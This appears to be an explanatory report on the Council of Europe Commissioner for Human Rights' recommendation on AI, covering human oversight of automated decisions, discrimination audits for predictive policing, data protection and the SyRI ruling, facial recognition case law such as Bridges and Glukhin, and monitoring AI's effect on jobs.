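States should also give people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it is automated and has no meaningful human intervention. At the very least, people should be able to have a human step in and consider their views before the decision takes effect. The timing matters for someone who depends on a benefit, because they could be unable to pay rent during the months it takes to win an appeal.

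An official who steps in may still not correct a biased system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some systems were "generic" and discriminated, while the researchers had programmed others to be fair.

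The professionals were equally likely to follow advice from the generic AI and the fair AI, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

One possible reason is that bias is hard to see in a single case. A loan officer who reads one reasonable-looking rejection can't tell that the system rejects women more often than similar men. Someone has to compare the results for many applicants, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. The overseers may also have been biased themselves. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants' choices reflected their own preferences as much with AI as without it.

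The study is strong evidence against relying on a human reviewer to make a biased system safe, but weaker evidence against the minimum in step 9, which also lets the person affected put their side of the case. An applicant who explains that the bank has confused her with someone else gives the loan officer information that the AI's recommendation did not contain. This can correct an individual mistake, though it probably won't reveal a pattern of discrimination.

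Step 9 also warns states about the "allure of objectivity" when someone disputes a result, which is the impression that an AI system is neutral because it is a machine. The experiment doesn't establish that the professionals were swayed by this impression, since they may have been unable to tell good advice from bad. In either case, courts should be sceptical when, for example, a bank defends a decision by pointing out that an employee approved it, because the approval alone isn't much evidence that the decision was fair.

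Human control is most urgent where an AI system can kill. The Framework Convention does not apply to national defence, so other rules would have to cover military AI even after the convention enters into force. Michael O'Flaherty, the present Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, published a statement, *AI in conflict* (2026), on 13 November 2026. According to *Európa Tanács* (Ancsy, 2026), a Hungarian news report, he noted that armed forces already use weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. He accepted that AI could help protect civilians if armed forces used it responsibly, but warned that such systems are often opaque and unpredictable.

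O'Flaherty called on governments to make it a legal principle that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of force and take responsibility for it. He urged them to use their meeting at the UN in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, where they were due to discuss opening negotiations on a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons.

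## Which rights get steps of their own, and what do those steps require?

Steps 6 to 8 cover equality, privacy, and a group of three rights (expression, assembly and association, and work). They deal with harms that can occur even when an authority assesses an AI system carefully and keeps people in charge of it, such as treating some groups worse than others or using data that nobody should have collected. Step 8 also includes a reminder to states that AI can affect all human rights, so the rights named are not a complete list.

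### Step 6: equality, with a special rule for the police

Member states must not use AI systems that discriminate or lead to discriminatory outcomes, and they must protect people from such systems when companies or others use them. They must prevent and mitigate the risk of discrimination, paying special attention to groups that AI is more likely to harm. The Recommendation lists women, children, older people, economically disadvantaged people, LGBTI people, people with disabilities, and "racial", ethnic or religious groups. Representatives of these groups should take part throughout the AI lifecycle.

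By including economically disadvantaged people, the recommendation goes beyond the EU's equality directives, which do not cover poverty. This matters in practice because welfare authorities use AI mainly on people with little money.

AI systems used by the police need the highest level of scrutiny, especially those for predictive policing, which estimate where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Before the police deploy a system, an independent auditor has to check it for discriminatory effects that could amount to profiling particular groups. If the auditor finds any, the police cannot use the system.

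This is stricter than the general duty. A welfare office that finds a risk of discrimination can reduce the risk and keep using the system, but police who find one cannot use the system at all. The developer could presumably correct the system and submit it to a new audit, though the police could not use the old version in the meantime.

The difference makes sense because a mistaken prediction can lead to a search or an arrest, and because predictive policing can reinforce its own errors. If software sends more patrols to one neighbourhood, officers will record more offences there. The developer may then train the next version on those records, which will seem to confirm that the neighbourhood needs more patrols.

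The Recommendation does not define "discriminatory outcomes", which is the weak point here. Amsterdam's Smart Check looked biased against different groups depending on the measure used. A police auditor would face the same problem with less reliable data, since nobody knows how many offences go unrecorded.

It is also unclear whether the police may justify a difference, as the ECHR allows on objective and reasonable grounds. If an auditor counted every unequal effect, justified or not, hardly any crime-mapping software would pass, because recorded crime and the make-up of the population vary between neighbourhoods. But the rule would achieve little if the police could simply assert that crime rates explain the difference. A workable audit would set the measure before testing and make the police prove any justification with evidence other than their own past records.

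The EU AI Act, by contrast, has since February 2025 banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, and it generally does not cover software that predicts where crimes will happen.

The two rules therefore cover different systems. The Act bans a personality-based crime score even if it is equally accurate for every group, whereas step 6 would allow the score if it passed the audit. A map of likely burglaries is usually outside the Act's ban, but step 6 would require an audit and would stop the police from using the map if it led to discrimination. Police forces could also add a few other facts to a profile and argue that, because of the word "solely", the ban no longer applies.

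The Council of Europe's *AI and discrimination* page lists a later recommendation on equality and AI that the Committee of Ministers, which represents member governments, adopted on 4 March 2026.

In September 2026, the Council of Europe published a method for detecting algorithmic discrimination, written by Louise Hooper, Ylja Remmits and Ioanna Papageorgiou. According to the Council's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026), the method helps equality bodies identify the algorithmic systems involved in a case, gather the necessary information, assess it legally and technically, and find possible remedies. Equality bodies from Belgium, Finland and Portugal worked on the project for two years.

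The first of these tasks is hard because a person who has lost a benefit may not know that an algorithm played any part. The Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026), on a trial seminar held that April, describes the method as a tool for caseworkers. It is therefore mainly for investigating suspected discrimination, whereas step 6 requires an audit before the police use a system on anyone. An auditor could still use much of the method.

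### Step 7: data protection and privacy

Step 7 applies whenever an AI system relies on personal data, including during development and testing. States must secure the right to private life and strike a fair balance between the purpose of the system and the rights at stake. They should also implement Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. The Commissioner took six principles from it:

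- The law must provide a legitimate basis for processing the data.
- The processing must be lawful, fair and transparent.
- Organisations must collect data for explicit, specified and legitimate purposes, and not use it in ways incompatible with them.
- The data must be adequate, relevant and not excessive for those purposes.
- It must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date.
- Organisations should keep it in a form that identifies people for no longer than they need to.

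The law must provide further safeguards for genetic and biometric data, for data on offences, criminal proceedings and convictions, and for data on "racial" or ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or other beliefs, health or sexual life. The main danger is discrimination, but refusing to handle any such data would make step 6 harder to follow, because an auditor can't compare a system's errors across ethnic groups without some information about ethnicity. A law could permit the use of such data for testing while forbidding officials to use the same data in decisions.

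Convention 108+ does not appear to be in force yet. It needs 38 ratifications, and Moldova's was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The total was still 34 when the treaty's committee met in June 2026. The delay matters less because the original Convention 108 of 1981 still binds the member states, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains very similar principles.

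### The SyRI ruling

A Dutch case shows how a court can apply these principles to an AI system. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a legal instrument that let the government link files from different public bodies to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. According to the State, its model gave points for each risk indicator, and more points for less probable indicators. People whose scores reached a cut-off became potential hits. Analysts checked these hits for errors, and the remaining cases became risk reports, which officials could keep for two years without telling the people concerned.

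The Hague District Court (2020) held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the ECHR because it had too few safeguards against misuse. The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the law had a legitimate purpose, and they did not object to using linked data to fight fraud.

The main failing was a lack of transparency. The law did not show which facts raised a person's risk or how the model worked, and the State withheld the model even from the court, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check the State's claim that SyRI was only a simple decision tree, and people could not easily defend themselves against a risk report.

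The law also did too little to limit the data that projects could use. It allowed 17 categories, and the judges found it "hard to imagine" any type of personal data outside them. Each public body decided whether a project needed its files, and no independent body reviewed the combined data beforehand. The State had assessed the law's general effects on data protection but did not assess each project separately, although the court knew of only five.

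The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect, according to its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. The court did not decide whether SyRI also violated the GDPR. The government did not appeal.

In its 2023 review, however, the Council of Europe wrote that the system had discriminatory effects and that people received mistaken repayment demands "that ruined families". The court made neither finding. The State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would make biased links, for example based on an immigration background. They could not tell whether the safeguards removed this risk. The repayment demands seem to come from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax administration wrongly ordered thousands of parents to repay benefits.

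The actual ruling is in some ways more useful to future claimants than the review's account of it. The claimants won without showing that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, because the State could not show that its secret system was proportionate.

### Can an authority use a model trained on scraped data?

The checklist for step 7 rules out AI systems trained on unlawfully collected data. Clearview AI's facial recognition service, which the company built from photographs it gathered online, is a clear example, and a police force that followed the checklist would not buy it. In 2022 the British data protection authority fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. Clearview disputed the regulator's jurisdiction, but a British appeal tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025.

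Large language models are a harder case. Developers train them on vast amounts of web text, including people's names, opinions and medical histories. Data protection law still protects personal information after someone has published it, but scraping it is not always unlawful. In the EU, developers often rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that allows processing without consent if the developer's interests outweigh those of the people concerned.

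The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepted in December 2024 that developers might be able to use this ground, depending on the circumstances. It added that unlawful training does not necessarily make later use of a model unlawful if the finished model contains no personal data, an exception the checklist does not include.

Read literally, the ban could exclude a whole model because of one unlawful source among millions. Authorities could rarely detect such a source, since developers do not publish their full training data. Under a more practical reading, the developer would have to explain the legal basis for its data collection, and the authority would have to refuse the model if the explanation was inadequate or a regulator had found the collection unlawful. The work would then fall on the developer, which knows where the data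 came from. More detailed guidance may follow, as the committee for Convention 108 was drafting guidelines on language models in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026).

### Step 8: three rights and different levels of duty

Step 8 is much firmer on some subjects than on others. On freedom of expression, states should "be mindful" of their duty to create a diverse information environment and of the harm that AI can do when platforms use it to remove or rank content. Being mindful is more an attitude than an action, so it would be hard to show that a government had failed to comply.

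States are also "encouraged to consider" regulating technology monopolies, because a concentration of AI expertise and power could restrict the flow of information. The checklist leaves this out. The EU has since passed the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the biggest platforms can use their market power, and the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess risks to freedom of expression, among other things.

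Content moderation also affects freedom of assembly and association, particularly where people find it hard to meet offline. The 2023 review adds that a wrongful removal can lead to a blocked account and even feed into algorithms that screen job candidates. The recommendation is firmer on facial recognition, which it says should be "strictly regulated", with clear legal limits and public transparency. ECNL's *AI systems should respect freedom of assembly and association* (2019), a civil society response, welcomed the recommendation's attention to these freedoms.

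### Should facial recognition be regulated or banned?

Others wanted to go further than the Commissioner. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a ban on the automated recognition of people in public spaces, and the UN human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, called for a moratorium until authorities could show that they complied with privacy and data protection standards and that the technology did not discriminate. Supporters of a ban argue that people cannot easily avoid showing their faces in public, and that they may stay away from a demonstration if the police can identify everyone there.

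South Wales Police tested live facial recognition as a way to find people faster than officers could by looking through a crowd. The force ran about 50 tests between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The software compared passers-by with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, including suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people. It deleted the faces that did not match, and an officer reviewed each match before deciding whether to act.

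Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged two of these deployments. He lost at first but won on three of five grounds in the Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020). The judges rejected the argument that live facial recognition was like ordinary CCTV, because the technology was new and automated, used sensitive data, and scanned large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law".

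The police had also prepared an inadequate data protection assessment and had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence of such bias, but British equality law still required the police to check for it. The audit in step 6 is based on a similar idea.

Bridges lost on proportionality, where the judges weighed the technology's potentially great benefits against its minor impact on him. Critics of facial recognition can reasonably object that this compares benefits for the whole public with the burden on one man, when the police may have scanned half a million faces. Automatic deletion does reduce the burden on each person, and the Court of Appeal called it "crucial".

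The ruling supports strict regulation more than a ban, because the police could fix the problems with clearer rules and better checks. It is less strict than step 8 in one respect, because the judges did not rule out setting the missing limits in police policies, while the Commissioner wanted them in legislation.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a more alarming use in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police found pictures of him with the figure on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration.

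Glukhin could not directly prove that the police had used facial recognition, but the Court accepted that they had, partly because Russia did not deny it and Russian law did not require the police to record such use. The Court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, though it did not rule out all police use of the technology. It also held that using facial recognition against a peaceful protester was incompatible with the values of a democratic society.

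*Glukhin* also shows the limits of telling states to regulate. Russia had legislation on biometric data, but it was so broad that it hardly restricted the police. Police can use the same camera network to find wanted criminals and protesters, and a government that wants to track protesters can write a permissive law.

In 2026 the rules still differ across Europe. The EU AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent specific serious threats such as terrorist attacks, or locate suspects of listed serious crimes. National law must permit these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser, which is a significant gap because the police can identify protesters just as well after a protest.

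Police in the United Kingdom, where the Act does not apply, continued to use the technology under national guidance issued after *Bridges*. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. Testing has improved. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory found that the live system used in South Wales and London showed no statistically significant racial difference in accuracy at the recommended setting, but produced more false matches for Black people at lower settings. An audit under step 6 would therefore have to cover the setting as well as the software.

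The Commissioner's position fits the case law, which allows facial recognition within narrow limits. The position would be stronger with a specific ban on identifying people, live or from recordings, because they took part in a peaceful protest. The police could still use the technology to look for a suspect in a violent crime, and people would have less reason to fear that attending a demonstration would put them in a police file.

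### Counting the jobs

Under Step 8, states should monitor the number and kinds of jobs AI creates and destroys, and plan for retraining. The ECHR does not contain a right to work, but states that accept the relevant article of the European Social Charter commit to aiming for high and stable employment.

Ordinary employment statistics can't provide this count because they don't show why a job appeared or disappeared. If a translation agency starts using AI, doesn't replace ten translators who leave, and hires three people to edit machine translations, it has seven fewer jobs even though it dismissed nobody. Some of those jobs might have disappeared even without AI, for example because a large client left.

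A statistical office would need to know which employers had adopted AI and for what tasks, and link this to payroll records by occupation. It could then compare these employers with similar ones that had not. It would also have to look for effects elsewhere, such as new jobs at the agency's software supplier or lost work for freelancers. The resulting estimate would have a wide margin of error.

Asking employers directly is cheaper but less reliable. Since March 2025, New York State has asked about automation in the notices that companies file before mass lay-offs. Companies may not want to blame AI, and the notices do not cover vacancies that companies never fill.

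No Council of Europe member state appears to publish a regular count of jobs created and lost through AI. The 2023 review mentions the working conditions of platform workers but gives no example of a state following this part of step 8. The United Kingdom came closer in January 2026 by announcing a government unit on AI and the future of work, though studying the labour market is different from counting these jobs. Governments can offer retraining without such a count. For example, a steady fall in vacancies for translators would justify helping them, even if nobody knew exactly how much of the fall AI had caused.
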